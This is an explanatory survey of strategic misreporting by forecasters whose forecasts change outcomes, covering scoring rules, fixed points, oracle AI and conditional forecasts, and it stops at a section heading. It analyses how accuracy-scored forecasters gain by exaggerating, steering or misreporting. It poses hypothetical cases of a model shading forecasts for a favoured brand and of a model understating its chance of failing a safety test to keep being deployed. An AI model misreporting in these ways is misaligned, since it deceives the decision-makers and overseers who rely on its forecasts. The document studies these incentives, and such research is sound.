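# Strategic misreporting by AI forecasters whose forecasts are acted on

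## Forecasts that change what they predict

Strategic misreporting means stating a probability or a number that differs from one's belief in order to influence what happens next. Economists and statisticians have studied it mainly in people, from weather forecasters to members of central bank committees. The same problem now arises for AI systems because firms, public agencies and private users ask them for forecasts and act on the answers. Those actions can change the event being forecast, as in the standard example of a bank run.

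The sociologist Robert Merton coined the phrase "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948 and explained it with a fictitious bank run, according to the handbook chapter *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009). Depositors wrongly come to believe that a bank is about to fail, so they withdraw their money, and the bank fails as a result.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, put numbers on a modern version. A newspaper's AI system publishes a probability *p* that a certain bank will suffer a run, and readers consult the figure when they decide whether to withdraw. The true probability of a run then becomes

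*p* − 1.5 (*p* − 0.1)(*p* − 0.6)(*p* − 0.9).

If the AI publishes a 40% chance that the bank will fail, the true probability becomes 35.5%, and if it publishes 75%, the true probability becomes about 77%. A forecast that changes the probability of the event it predicts is called a performative forecast. In this example, only 10%, 60% and 90% are fixed points, meaning forecasts that match the probability that results from publishing them. The newspaper's question therefore has three correct answers, with very different prospects for depositors. The bank will probably survive if the AI publishes 10% and probably fail if it publishes 90%, even though its loans and reserves are the same in both cases.

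Other situations have no correct forecast. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives a simplified epidemic as an example. Officials impose social distancing whenever the forecast probability of a large wave of Covid-19 exceeds 50%, and distancing always prevents the wave. A forecast above 50%, such as 80%, is therefore self-defeating because it leads officials to prevent the wave. If the forecast is 50% or lower, such as 20%, officials do nothing and the wave arrives, so every possible forecast is wrong.

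### How scoring rules reward honesty

The usual way to get honest probabilities from a forecaster is to reward accuracy. A scoring rule is a formula that turns a stated probability and the actual outcome into a score. The Brier score, which dates from 1950, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower scores are better. The log score is the logarithm of the probability given to the outcome that occurred, so higher scores are better. The two rules differ most at the extremes. If a forecaster gives 0% to an event that then happens, the Brier score is 1, the worst possible, while the log score is minus infinity.

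Suppose a forecaster cannot influence an event and believes it has a 70% chance of happening. The table compares an honest report of 70% with reports of 60% and 80%.

| Report | Brier score if the event happens | Brier score if it does not | Expected Brier score | Expected log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.22 | −0.632 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 | −0.611 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.22 | −0.639 |

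Under both rules, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. If a forecaster believes the event has probability *b* and reports *r*, the expected Brier score is *b*(1 − *b*) + (*r* − *b*)², where lower is better. The first term measures how uncertain the event is, and the report does not affect it. The second term is the penalty for reporting something other than one's belief, and it is zero only when *r* equals *b*.

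Statisticians call a scoring rule strictly proper if stating one's true belief is the only way to get the best expected score, provided the forecast does not affect the outcome. Many reasonable-looking rules are not strictly proper. For example, if the penalty were the gap between report and outcome rather than the square of that gap, a forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely would expect a penalty of 0.42 for reporting 70% but only 0.30 for reporting 100%, and so would have an incentive to exaggerate.

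The assumption that forecasts do not influence outcomes is as old as the theory. In a letter to the economist Martin Shubik, the computer scientist John McCarthy (1981) summarised his 1956 paper on the value of information. A client pays a weatherman according to the probabilities he stated and the weather that followed, and the first problem is to make him state his actual subjective probabilities. The client then chooses an action whose payoff depends on the weather. McCarthy therefore allowed for clients acting on forecasts, but he ruled out any effect on the weather. Boeken and colleagues quote his assumption that "neither the forecaster nor the [principal] can influence the predicted event" and add that most later work on scoring rules assumes the same, usually without saying so. The assumption is harmless for rain but false for bank runs, epidemics and share prices.

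### Three motives for misreporting

A forecaster may misreport to improve its accuracy score, to bring about a particular decision, or to secure a particular treatment for itself. These motives are easy to confuse because each can produce the same false number.

**Accuracy.** When a forecast affects the event, the forecaster can influence the term *b*(1 − *b*). This term shrinks as the event becomes more certain in either direction, so a forecaster can improve its score by making the world more predictable. In the bank-run example, publishing 60% yields an expected Brier score of 0.24, while 10% and 90% each yield 0.09, although all three forecasts are accurate. The best expected score, 0.054, comes from falsely announcing that a run is 100% certain, which raises its true probability to 94.6%. An AI system optimizing only its Brier score would therefore overstate the danger and make a run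 more likely. How far this result generalizes is a question for the theory of performative forecasts.

People can face the same incentive. An epidemiologist in the distancing example who wanted only a good Brier score would publish exactly 50%. The officials would do nothing, the wave would arrive, and the score would be 0.25. At 51%, distancing would prevent the wave and the score would be slightly worse, at 0.26. A forecaster may also control the event outright. *Predicting Own Action* (Oka, Todo et al., 2014) contrasts forecasts of tomorrow's weather, for which any proper scoring rule works, with a crowdsourcing worker's forecast of when she will photograph a certain place. She can name a time and then keep to it to improve her score, even if another time would have suited her better.

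**The decision.** The forecaster cares what the deciding body does. The deciding body is the committee, agency or other principal that receives a forecast and acts on it. In *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, Boutilier (2011) imagines a mayor who must hold a ceremony in either the town park or a private banquet facility, and who will book the facility if the chance of rain passes some threshold. The local weather forecaster is related to the facility's owner, or stands to receive a small kickback. The forecast can't change the weather, so the first motive is absent.

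If the threshold is 40% and the forecaster's belief is 30%, reporting 41% moves the ceremony indoors and worsens the expected Brier score by 0.11 squared, or about 0.012. The penalty is quadratic, so a small lie near a threshold barely worsens the score, and the kickback need not be large to outweigh it. Moving a report away from one's belief to influence a decision is called shading. In Boutilier's other example, a member of a hiring committee misstates the odds that a candidate will accept a competing offer, so that the committee makes its offers in the order that favours someone else.

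A similar problem could arise if a hospital asked a language model how likely a cheap generic drug is to work as well as an established brand. If the developer had trained the model, by design or by accident, to favour the brand, the model would have a stake in the purchase, much as the weather forecaster has a stake in the banquet.

**Treatment of the forecaster.** Forecasters also care what happens to them afterwards. For people this mostly means reputation, promotion and funding, and the way an institution gives out rewards can remove the incentive for honesty that a good scoring rule creates. For example, every entrant in a contest might believe that an event has a 70% chance, with a prize only for the best Brier score. Entrants who report 70% tie with one another. One who reports 100% has a 70% chance of beating them all, with a score of 0 against their 0.09. Because the prize depends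 on rank, an entrant can have reason to report 100% even though the expected score is worse, at 0.30 instead of 0.21.

For an AI system, the counterpart of medical treatment is deployment, retraining or restriction. A developer might ask its model how likely it is to fail a coming safety test, intending to limit the model's use if the probability is high. A model with any tendency to preserve its own deployment would have a reason to give a low probability. This case and the hospital case are hypothetical, and having a reason to misreport does not show that any trained system does so.

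### Misreporting, error and bias

In a strategic misreport, the forecaster reports something other than its belief because of the report's consequences. Most bad forecasts are not strategic. Someone who says 70% about an event that then fails to happen may have made no mistake, since such events should fail to happen three times in ten. Someone who faithfully reports what poor information suggests has made an honest error. Bias is a systematic error in the beliefs themselves, as when an engineer sincerely expects every project to finish early.

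A forecaster is well calibrated if, among all the occasions on which it says 70%, the event happens about 70% of the time. Poor calibration shows that something is wrong but not what. Suppose a forecaster says 80% on a hundred occasions and the event happens on only sixty. It may have been overconfident. It may have believed 60% and inflated the figure to get attention. Or 80% may have been accurate for what would happen if nobody reacted, but its audience took precautions that prevented twenty of the events.

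Good calibration doesn't rule out steering either. The newspaper's AI could publish a 90% chance of a run in many cities with identical banks and see runs in nine out of ten. Its forecasts would be well calibrated, but forecasts of 10% would have been just as accurate and harmed far fewer depositors. Oesterheld and colleagues use fixed points as their standard of honesty, but they consider an incentive to steer towards more predictable fixed points undesirable even when the resulting forecasts are roughly accurate. Strictly speaking, this steering involves no misreporting, and comparing forecasts with outcomes will not reveal it.

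Establishing misreporting requires some evidence of belief that is independent of the report. For a person, this might be a private forecast to compare with the public one. It is less clear that the notion of belief applies to AI systems, and Oesterheld and colleagues say they assume a model has explicit beliefs with which its reports can agree or disagree. A workable test is to ask the system the same question twice, once when a decision depends on the answer and once when none does. If training led the hospital's model to believe that the generic drug is inferior, its low forecast is bias. If the model gives the drug an 80% chance when no decision depends on the answer and 50% when the hospital is about to buy, misreporting becomes the more likely explanation, though the change of wording may also have shifted its estimate.

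### AI forecasters and the oracle proposal

The older kind of AI forecaster is a statistical model that predicts a single quantity for a single purpose. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) describes several whose predictions are performative. A bank's model rates a borrower as likely to default, the bank charges a higher interest rate, and the extra cost helps to cause the default. A hospital's model flags a patient as likely to be readmitted, and the follow-up care it triggers keeps the patient at home. A mortality model can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment from a patient who then dies. These effects are serious but normally not strategic, because a model that only fits past records has no belief, separate from its output, that it could misreport.

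The newer kind is a general-purpose language model. A user asks it a question about the future, and it replies with a probability and an argument for it, often after searching the news. Its training text includes a great deal about how people respond to forecasts, and it can reason about who is asking and why. Scoring rules are also directly relevant, because developers train language models to predict text by minimizing the negative of the log score. The incentives a model absorbs, if any, depend a good deal on how developers train it for forecasting in particular.

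Well before such models existed, AI safety researchers had proposed building an oracle AI, which would make predictions in answer to questions and take no other action. Oesterheld and colleagues cite versions of the idea from 2012 onwards by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and others. Its appeal is that a machine without goals of its own might be very useful and also safe, even if it were far more capable than people. Strictly proper scoring rules looked like a natural objective for such a system.

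A forecast that people act on can change the outcome it predicts. Rubi and Johannes, in a post on the AI Alignment Forum, consider a highly trusted oracle that forecasts the stock market. If it predicts a rise, people buy and prices rise, and if it predicts a fall, they sell and prices fall. Either forecast would come true, so an oracle judged on accuracy has a reason to prefer whichever leaves the market more predictable. Rubi and Johannes would prefer an oracle that ignores the consequences of its own forecast when choosing it, but they know of no training method that reliably produces one. According to a related post, *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*, a strictly proper scoring rule leads an AI to state its belief if that belief stays fixed whatever the AI says and the AI has adopted the score as its goal. The stock-market oracle fails the first condition,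 and the second is uncertain for any trained system. A model that never adopted the score as its goal has no reason to manipulate the market for the sake of accuracy, but it may have other reasons to distort its forecasts.

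## What accuracy scoring rewards when a forecast moves its own outcome

A scoring rule can reward an honest forecast only if one exists. The distancing example had none, and the bank-run example had three. Economists disagreed about whether such forecasts exist long before anyone asked how to reward the forecaster.

### Whether an honest forecast exists

In 1928 Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic forecasting was impossible in principle, because a forecast published with authority would change the behaviour it described. According to *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), the first formal replies came in 1954. Grunberg and Modigliani studied price forecasts in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), and Herbert Simon studied election forecasts, which can draw voters towards the leader or the underdog. All three concluded that a public forecast can come true even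 though people react to it, provided the outcome responds to the forecast continuously (without jumps).

For a single probability, a drawing can prove this. The forecast runs along the bottom of a square and the resulting probability runs up the side, both from 0% to 100%. Forecasts that equal the resulting probability lie on the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. The curve showing the resulting probability for each forecast starts on or above the diagonal at the left edge and ends on or below it at the right edge. If the curve has no breaks, it must touch the diagonal somewhere, and that point is a fixed point.

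The 1954 result is weakest in assuming that the outcome responds continuously to the forecast. If officials impose distancing as soon as a forecast passes 50%, the curve jumps at that point and can skip the diagonal, where forecast and outcome are equal. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) reports that some later writers thought continuous reactions so unrealistic that the result would rarely apply. Continuity is probably a fair assumption for a crowd, such as thousands of depositors whose different thresholds add up to a fairly smooth response, but it is a poor one for a single committee with one threshold. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found another limit using a model of market exchange under uncertainty. He showed that even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, a correct public prediction may not exist unless it rests on a very narrow class of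 data.

### The model

Oesterheld and colleagues take up the next question. If an honest forecast exists, will a forecaster paid only for accuracy give it?

In their model the forecaster reports *p*, which is one probability or, when there are several possible outcomes, a list of them. A function *f* gives the probabilities that the forecaster expects to follow from that report. The forecaster chooses the *p* with the highest expected score, written *S*(*p*, *f*(*p*)), and this report is called performatively optimal. The report affects both entries of *S*, whereas in ordinary scoring theory the second is a fixed belief. A report is honest if *p* = *f*(*p*). The forecaster knows *f*, but the deciding body does not.

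### Why certainty scores well

An honest forecaster's expected Brier score, where lower is better, is *b*(1 − *b*) for an event with probability *b*, so a forecaster with influence gains by pushing *b* towards 0% or 100%. No strictly proper rule removes this kind of incentive by giving honest forecasters the same expected score at every probability. Once a forecaster has reported *r*, it will receive one fixed score if the event happens and another if it does not, so its expected score is a straight line when plotted against the event's true probability. For honesty to be the only best policy, the curve of honest scores (plotted so that higher is better) must lie above every such line except at the single point where they touch. The curve therefore bends upwards everywhere, and from any probability between 0% and 100% it rises in at least one direction, so a forecaster that can move the probability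 in that direction improves its expected score.

### A worked example

Suppose a forecaster publishes the chance that inflation will pass some level next year. A high figure leads people to buy early, which pushes prices up. If the forecaster reports *x*, the true probability is

0.7 + 0.2(*x* − 0.7).

The forecast thus moves the event's probability a fifth of the way from 70% to the reported value. Only a report of 70% matches the resulting probability. The table splits the expected Brier score into the uncertainty of the event and the penalty for misstating its probability. Lower scores are better.

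| Report | True probability | Uncertainty | Penalty | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 68.0% | 0.2176 | 0.0064 | 0.2240 |
| 70% | 70.0% | 0.2100 | 0 | 0.2100 |
| 76.7% | 71.3% | 0.2045 | 0.0028 | 0.2073 |
| 80% | 72.0% | 0.2016 | 0.0064 | 0.2080 |
| 83.3% | 72.7% | 0.1986 | 0.0114 | 0.2100 |
| 90% | 74.0% | 0.1924 | 0.0256 | 0.2180 |

Any report between 70% and 83.3% beats the honest one. To find the best, let *d* be the amount by which the report exceeds 70%. The true probability is then 0.7 + 0.2*d*, and the report overstates it by 0.8*d*. The expected Brier score is

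(0.7 + 0.2*d*)(0.3 − 0.2*d*) + (0.8*d*)² = 0.21 − 0.08*d* + 0.6*d*².

This is lowest at *d* = 0.08/1.2, or about 0.067, which gives a report of about 76.7% and a true probability of about 71.3%. The term −0.08*d* is the benefit of making the event more certain, which grows in proportion to *d*. The penalty for exaggerating grows with the square of *d*, so it is negligible when the exaggeration is small. Some exaggeration therefore improves the expected score, however weakly the forecast influences the outcome.

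Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe two ways to score well when forecasts have effects. A forecaster can learn, which means fitting the world as it is, or steer, which means making the world easier to predict. In this example, the exaggerated report of 76.7% does worse at learning, since it would have worsened the score by 0.0044 if the probability had stayed at 70%. But steering improves the score by 0.0071, for a net gain of 0.0027.

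The same algebra works for other numbers. Let *h* be the honest report and *a* the influence, meaning the change in the true probability for each unit of change in the report. The expected Brier score is

*h*(1 − *h*) − *a*(2*h* − 1)*d* + (1 − 2*a*)*d*²,

and the best report exceeds the honest one by

*d* = *a*(2*h* − 1) / (2 − 4*a*).

*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) derives this formula in a more general form that also allows for audits. The formula holds as long as *a* is below one half and the resulting report lies between 0% and 100%. If the honest answer is 70%, the best report reaches 100% at an influence of 0.375 and stays there for any stronger influence up to 1. At 0.375, the true probability is 81%, so the forecaster overstates it by 19 percentage points.

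The formula gives a positive *d* when the honest answer is above 50% and a negative *d* when it is below, so such a forecaster looks overconfident to an observer. In the inflation example, events it forecast at 76.7% would happen 71.3% of the time, and the observer would need nearly 300 such forecasts before the gap exceeded two standard errors.

Accuracy scoring can also reward understatement instead of exaggeration. Chan considers forecasts that partly defeat themselves, as when a confident prediction of victory keeps the favourite's supporters at home. In Chan's version, more extreme forecasts make the race closer. If the favourite would have a 70% chance with no confident forecast in circulation, the honest report is 67.5%, but a report of about 64.8% gets the best Brier score and leaves the true chance at 68.3%. The lower report scores better because a less confident forecast makes the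 result more predictable.

### How general the problem is

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, for any strictly proper scoring rule and any honest answer strictly between 0% and 100%, there is a world in which that answer is the only fixed point but another report scores better. The inflation example is therefore not a peculiarity of the Brier score or of one convenient function.

The proof starts with a case in which the event's true probability always equals the forecaster's report. Every report is then honest, but some report scores better than 70%. Under the Brier score, where lower is better, the best reports are 0% and 100%. If the influence is slightly weaker, so that a report of *x* produces a true probability of 0.7 + 0.99(*x* − 0.7), the only honest report is 70%, with an expected score of 0.21. A report of 100% produces a true probability of 99.7% and an expected score of 0.003.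 The penalty for overstating the probability by 0.3 percentage points is much smaller than the gain from making the outcome nearly certain.

How often does this happen? At the best report, provided it is not at 0% or 100%, the benefit of a further nudge must equal its cost. The benefit is the influence multiplied by the slope of the honest-score curve. The cost is the gap between report and truth multiplied by the curve's curvature, which measures how sharply it bends. So

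gap = influence × slope ÷ curvature.

An honest report has a gap of zero. It can be optimal only if the influence is also zero there or if the curve is level there, as the Brier score's is at 50%. Oesterheld and colleagues show that if *f* is drawn at random from a suitably smooth and spread-out family of functions, the probability that an optimal report is honest (a fixed point of *f*) is zero. The theorem excludes reports of exactly 0% or 100%, which can be both honest and optimal. It also excludes functions with jumps, so it does not cover a committee that acts only when a forecast crosses a threshold.

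The same relation limits how far the best report can be from the truth, even when that report is 0% or 100%. Under the Brier score with two outcomes, the gap is at most the influence times the report's distance from 50%. For the inflation forecast that is 0.2 × 0.267, or 5.3 percentage points, which matches the gap between 76.7% and 71.3% up to rounding. Since no report is more than 50 points from 50%, the gap is at most half the influence. This maximum is easy to reach. With an influence of one half and an honest answer just above 50%, the best report is 100% and the truth is about 75%, a gap of about 25 points.

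The log score does better, with a maximum gap between the report and the true probability of about 0.22 times the influence. In the inflation example, the forecaster would report 75.2% and the true probability would be 71.0%. But when the event is rare, a gap that is small in percentage points can be a large share of the risk under either rule. For a bank run with an honest probability of 1% and an influence of 0.2, the best report is 0% under the Brier score and about 0.4% under the log score. The true chance given the log-score report is about 0.9%, so anyone using that report to decide how much insurance to buy would be working from less than half the real risk.

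### Designing a better rule

If the error depends on slope divided by curvature, a designer can look for a rule that makes this ratio small everywhere. Oesterheld and colleagues find such a rule for events with two outcomes. Its honest-score curve is proportional to e raised to the power *Kb*, so the ratio of slope to curvature is 1/*K* at every probability. A large enough *K* makes the error as small as the designer likes. With *K* = 20, the inflation forecaster would report 71.25% when the truth was 70.25%, an error of one percentage point instead of five.

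The drawback of this rule is its very uneven stakes. The penalty for a small error is proportional to e to the power 20*b*, so misstating a 90% probability is penalized nearly nine million times as heavily as misstating a 10% probability by the same amount. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that one could hardly pay a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy near two thirds and a few cents for accuracy near one half. An AI model trained on such a score might forecast poorly at probabilities where little is at stake. They also prove that any rule with a comparable guarantee must have stakes that become exponentially more uneven as the permitted error shrinks, even among probabilities between 25% and 75%.

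With three or more outcomes, no strictly proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small. A three-way election shows roughly why. If a close race for second place splits the opposition and makes the leader safer, a forecaster could report the second and third candidates as closer than they are and score better because the leader's win is more certain. When there are only two outcomes, a report can only be too high or too low, and the designer can penalize both errors heavily. A third outcome turns the honest-score curve into a surface, and the forecaster can move its report along a contour line, where the honest score stays the same. The proof constructs a world in which each such move shifts the true probabilities toward a higher honest score.

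When influence is weak, the impossibility proof establishes an unavoidable error of only about 0.013 times the influence, or roughly a quarter of a percentage point at an influence of 0.2. The real minimum may be larger, but the theorem does not show that the unavoidable error is large enough to matter.

A deciding body can also reduce each forecaster's influence. Oesterheld and colleagues analyse a simplified prediction market in which the public forecast is a weighted average of many reports, and traders whose reports have less weight have less incentive to distort them. If ten equally weighted forecasters gave the inflation forecast and only their average reached the public, each would report about 70.5%. This works only if they act separately, because ten copies of one AI model that coordinated their reports would together have the same influence as a sole forecaster.

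### Random worlds

To see how large the errors might typically be, Oesterheld and colleagues generated 1,000 random worlds, each with five possible outcomes, and computed the best report in each under a rule equivalent to the Brier score. Every world was linear, meaning that the true probabilities were a mixture of five randomly drawn distributions, weighted by the reported probabilities. They abandoned 52 runs that had not finished within 120 seconds, which left 948.

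The mean inaccuracy was 0.100, measured as the straight-line distance between the reported and the true probabilities. A forecaster that overstated one outcome by seven percentage points and understated another by seven would be about that far off. Inaccuracy varied widely between worlds, with a standard deviation of 0.077. It was below 0.042 in a quarter of them, below 0.076 in half, and above 0.138 in a quarter. The reports were further from the fixed point, 0.152 on average, because the true probabilities had moved part of the way with the report.

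The error correlated only moderately with the strength of influence (0.31). It correlated somewhat more strongly (0.41) with the honest answer's distance from equal chances for all five outcomes, as one would expect if the slope of the honest-score curve matters as much as the influence does.

These figures show that an ordinary scoring rule alone can lead to substantial misreporting, even when the forecaster has no bad intent or interest in the decision, but they are not estimates for real forecasts. The published averages imply a mean influence of about 0.56, far more than most forecasters have over most events. The five distributions were also random, so a forecast of recession was as likely to cause a boom as a recession. Real audiences respond more sensibly and less linearly, and nobody has measured *f* for a typical public forecast.

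### Choosing among forecasts that would all come true

When there are several fixed points, like the 10%, 60% and 90% in the bank-run example, a forecaster can honestly report any of them. If it picks the one that will score best, it is still influencing the outcome to improve its score, just as it could by lying.

No strictly proper rule can score three fixed points equally, because its honest-score curve bends upwards everywhere. For the same reason, a fixed point that lies between two others never scores highest of the three. Under the Brier score, 10% and 90% tie. The exponential rule favours 90%, because its honest score always rises with the probability. Applying the same rule to the chance that the bank survives would reverse the preference. That might be useful, but only to a designer who knows which outcome is better and is willing to have the forecaster work towards it.

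Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that if a model does report fixed points, one could use it only where there is a single, desirable one. This precaution is not enough for a forecaster that maximizes its score. One of their constructions has a single fixed point at 80%. For reports below that, the true probability stays very close to the report, and no report can push it above 80%. In the version they draw, a report of 0% makes the true probability 2.4%. The expected Brier score is then 0.024, which is better than the 0.16 for honestly reporting 80%. Because the report is nearly accurate, a check of forecasts against outcomes would find little wrong, even though the forecaster has made a likely event very unlikely. That is good if the event is a bank run, but harmful if it is the success of a vaccination campaign.

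### Whether the forecaster must know its influence

All of these results concern an ideal forecaster that knows *f* and takes it into account. Both assumptions are strong.

A forecaster can misreport strategically without knowing its exact influence. For any given report, the expected score is linear in the true probability, so a forecaster unsure of its influence can use its average estimate. One that gives even odds to an influence of zero and an influence of 0.4 behaves as if it were certain of 0.2. The belief doesn't have to be correct either. If the inflation forecaster believes that its influence is 0.2 when nobody is listening, it will still report 76.7%, and the true probability will be 70%.

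Learning about the influence from scores alone is much harder. Reporting 76.7% instead of 70% improves the Brier score by an average of 0.0027 per forecast, while individual scores vary by about 0.2 from one forecast to the next. A forecaster that tried both policies would need roughly 50,000 independent forecasts under each before the difference exceeded two standard errors. Few human forecasters make that many comparable predictions in a lifetime. The incentive is more likely to matter where the influence is strong, or where the forecaster can work out the effect by reasoning about its audience.

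A forecaster might also know that its reports affect the outcome but not exploit this, instead treating the latest probability as a fact and trying only to match it. In the inflation example, a first report of 50% produces a true probability of 66%. Reporting 66% produces 69.2%, reporting 69.2% produces 69.8%, and the sequence settles at the honest 70%. Treutlein and Hudson, in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, study forecasters of this kind, which some methods of training AI systems may produce. Such a forecaster ends up at a fixed point even though it doesn't choose one to improve its score. In the bank-run example, the bank's fate depends on an arbitrary starting point: a first report slightly below 60% leads step by step to 10%, and one slightly above 60% leads to 90%.

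A forecaster can make its forecasts match outcomes even if it doesn't know *f* and *f* isn't continuous. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that a learner which only publishes forecasts and observes what follows can become well calibrated, with an error that shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of observations. The learner may randomize its forecasts. In the distancing example, officials do nothing at 50% and prevent the wave at anything higher, so a forecaster could choose at random between 50% and 50.1%. The wave would arrive about half the time, and an observer who rounded the forecasts to whole percentages would find them well calibrated.

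They would also be nearly useless to anyone planning for the wave. Perdomo proves that forecasts can pass every calibration test of this kind and still explain none of the variation in outcomes and have the worst expected score of any available forecasts. In a world where every forecast comes true, giving everyone a 50% chance of recovering from an illness would be perfectly calibrated, and half of them would fail to recover. A forecast of 100% would be equally well calibrated, and everyone would recover. Perdomo therefore treats a forecast's influence on outcomes as a possible benefit as well as a danger. A scoring rule that rewards certainty would score the 100% forecast above the 50% one, but it would give the same high score to a forecast of 0%, under which no one would recover.

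## What accuracy scoring rewards when a body chooses its action from the forecast

A forecast of a bank run affects thousands of depositors at once, whereas a forecast given to a deciding body often influences events through one choice, such as whether to impose social distancing. In that case, the forecaster can describe what would happen under each option and let the body choose. This can make a correct answer possible when no single forecast would be correct, but it also gives the forecaster a new reason to lie.

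### Forecasting each action separately

*Correct Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules in Performative Prediction* (Boeken, 2026) gives a less extreme version of the epidemic example. The chance of a large wave is 80% if officials do nothing and 25% if they impose distancing, which they do whenever the forecast exceeds 50%. Again, no single forecast is correct, because a forecast above 50% lowers the true chance to 25%, while a forecast of 50% or less leaves it at 80%.

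Suppose the forecaster instead gives two forecasts, an 80% risk without distancing and a 25% risk with it. Officials choose distancing because the risk is lower, and the 25% forecast is accurate. A conditional forecast is a set like this, with one forecast for each action the body might take. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change publishes something similar when it projects temperatures for several scenarios of future pollution.

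Conditioning on the action removes the forecast's influence only if the forecast affects the outcome solely through the action. Once officials have chosen a policy, the chance of a wave must be the same whatever the forecast was. Boeken and colleagues prove that when we know only which variables can affect which, the action must block every path from forecast to outcome for us to be sure that a correct conditional forecast exists.

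The condition can fail in several ways. Citizens who read "80%" might stay at home without any order from officials. The list of actions may also be too coarse. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) gives the example of a diner who asks for a forecast about each nearby restaurant but not about each dish. The forecaster can still influence what the diner orders, for example by predicting that the diner will not enjoy the meal, which leads the diner to choose something cheap.

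A less obvious failure occurs when officials know something the forecaster does not. Suppose they also see hospital admissions, and impose distancing if either the forecast or the admissions look bad. If they impose it after a low forecast, admissions must have been bad. After a high forecast, they would have imposed it whatever the admissions showed, so a wave is less likely in that case. The chance of a wave given distancing then depends on the forecast again.

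Forecasters in Germany and Poland avoided the problem differently during the second wave of Covid-19. As Boeken and colleagues note, these forecasters predicted only a short time ahead, too soon for new public health measures to have much effect on the numbers.

Conditional forecasts also help a model that learns only from past records. In another of Hudson's examples, an intensive care unit gives extra care to patients whose forecast risk of death exceeds 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without the extra care and 20% with it. A forecast of 90% triggers the care, 20% of these patients die, and retraining on their records lowers the forecast to 20%. The unit then withholds the care, 90% die, and the next retraining raises the forecast again. A model that estimates separate risks for treated and untreated patients settles on 20% and 90%. This forecast is performatively stable,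 meaning that it scores best against the outcomes it has produced, so retraining does not change it. Boeken and colleagues' proof assumes that the unit keeps using both options at least occasionally, since otherwise there would be no new records for one of them.

### The incentive to steer

A forecaster that considers how its forecast will affect the decision may behave quite differently, because the body can check only the forecast for the action it takes. The computer scientists Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm demonstrated this in 2010, in *Decision Rules and Decision Markets*, with an example that Hudson retells.

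Suppose an agency will fund one of two programmes. Programme A has a 50% chance of success and programme B a 25% chance. The agency's decision rule is to fund the programme with the higher forecast. The table compares honest reports with reports that understate A. Higher log scores and lower Brier scores are better.

| Report for A | Report for B | Programme funded | Expected log score | Expected Brier score |
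|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | A | −0.693 | 0.250 |
| 20% | 25% | B | −0.562 | 0.188 |

Understating A's chance of success improves the forecaster's score but halves the chance that the funded programme succeeds. The forecaster scores better when the agency funds B only because B's probable failure is easier to predict than the outcome of A, which is equally likely to succeed or fail. The false 20% forecast for A doesn't lower the score, because the agency never runs A and so can't check it. The forecast for B is accurate, so the forecaster will look well calibrated in the agency's records.

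When the only outcomes are success and failure, both scores favour options whose chance of success is far from 50%. If every option is more likely to succeed than to fail, the best option is also the most predictable, so a forecaster gets its best score by being honest. But the worst option is the most predictable when every option is more likely to fail, and the forecaster then gets its best score by steering the body towards that option. Funders of speculative research are in this second situation, because they choose among projects that will probably fail.

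In the intensive care example, steering would lead to more deaths. If the unit asks for a single forecast, the forecaster gets its best expected Brier score, 0.13, by reporting exactly 70%, and the patient goes without extra care. If the unit asks for a conditional forecast, the honest answer is 90% without care and 20% with it. The unit then provides the care, and the forecaster's expected score is 0.16. If the forecaster instead puts the risk *with* care above 90%, the care looks useless, so the unit withholds it and the expected score improves to 0.09.

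Sometimes the forecaster must also misreport the probability for the action that the body takes. Boeken describes a decision rule under which honest reports of 50% and 25% lead to the less predictable action, while reports of 40% for both lead to the more predictable one. Reporting 40% for the 25% action makes that forecast somewhat less accurate, but the expected Brier score is still better than under honest reporting, at 0.21 instead of 0.25. Comparing forecasts with outcomes would eventually expose this lie, unlike the one about programme A.

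### The impossibility result

Othman and Sandholm studied a single forecaster advising a body that always takes the action with the most favourable forecast. They considered symmetric scoring rules, which treat all outcomes alike regardless of which ones the body wants. They proved that no such rule can both make honesty about the chosen action the forecaster's only best policy and ensure that the body takes the action it would choose if it knew the truth.

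Under a symmetric, strictly proper rule, the curve of an honest forecaster's expected score bends upwards and is symmetric around 50%, so the expected score is lowest when the chance of success is 50%. In the programme example, the agency prefers a 50% chance of success to a 25% chance, but an honest forecaster expects a better score when the chance is 25%.

The result does not hold without symmetry. Suppose the agency gives the forecaster one point if the funded programme succeeds and then deducts the Brier score. An honest forecaster whose programme has a chance *b* of success expects *b* − *b*(1 − *b*), which is *b*². Since this rises with *b*, the forecaster wants the agency to fund the better programme. In the example, the forecaster expects 0.25 points from being honest and 0.0625 from understating A. Othman and Sandholm themselves found workable rules for one good and one bad outcome.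 Symmetric rules are attractive because nobody has to decide how good each outcome is. That decision is easy for success and failure but hard for the many possible results of a change in interest rates.

Boeken and colleagues prove a broader result that allows for other decision rules. Under any strictly proper scoring rule, some outcomes are easier to forecast than others, and for any such scoring rule, some way of choosing actions makes a dishonest conditional forecast score better than the honest one. This remains true when the body gives every action some chance of being chosen, so randomising alone does not ensure that honesty scores best.

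Four proposed remedies each give up something that these results take for granted.

### Randomising the decision

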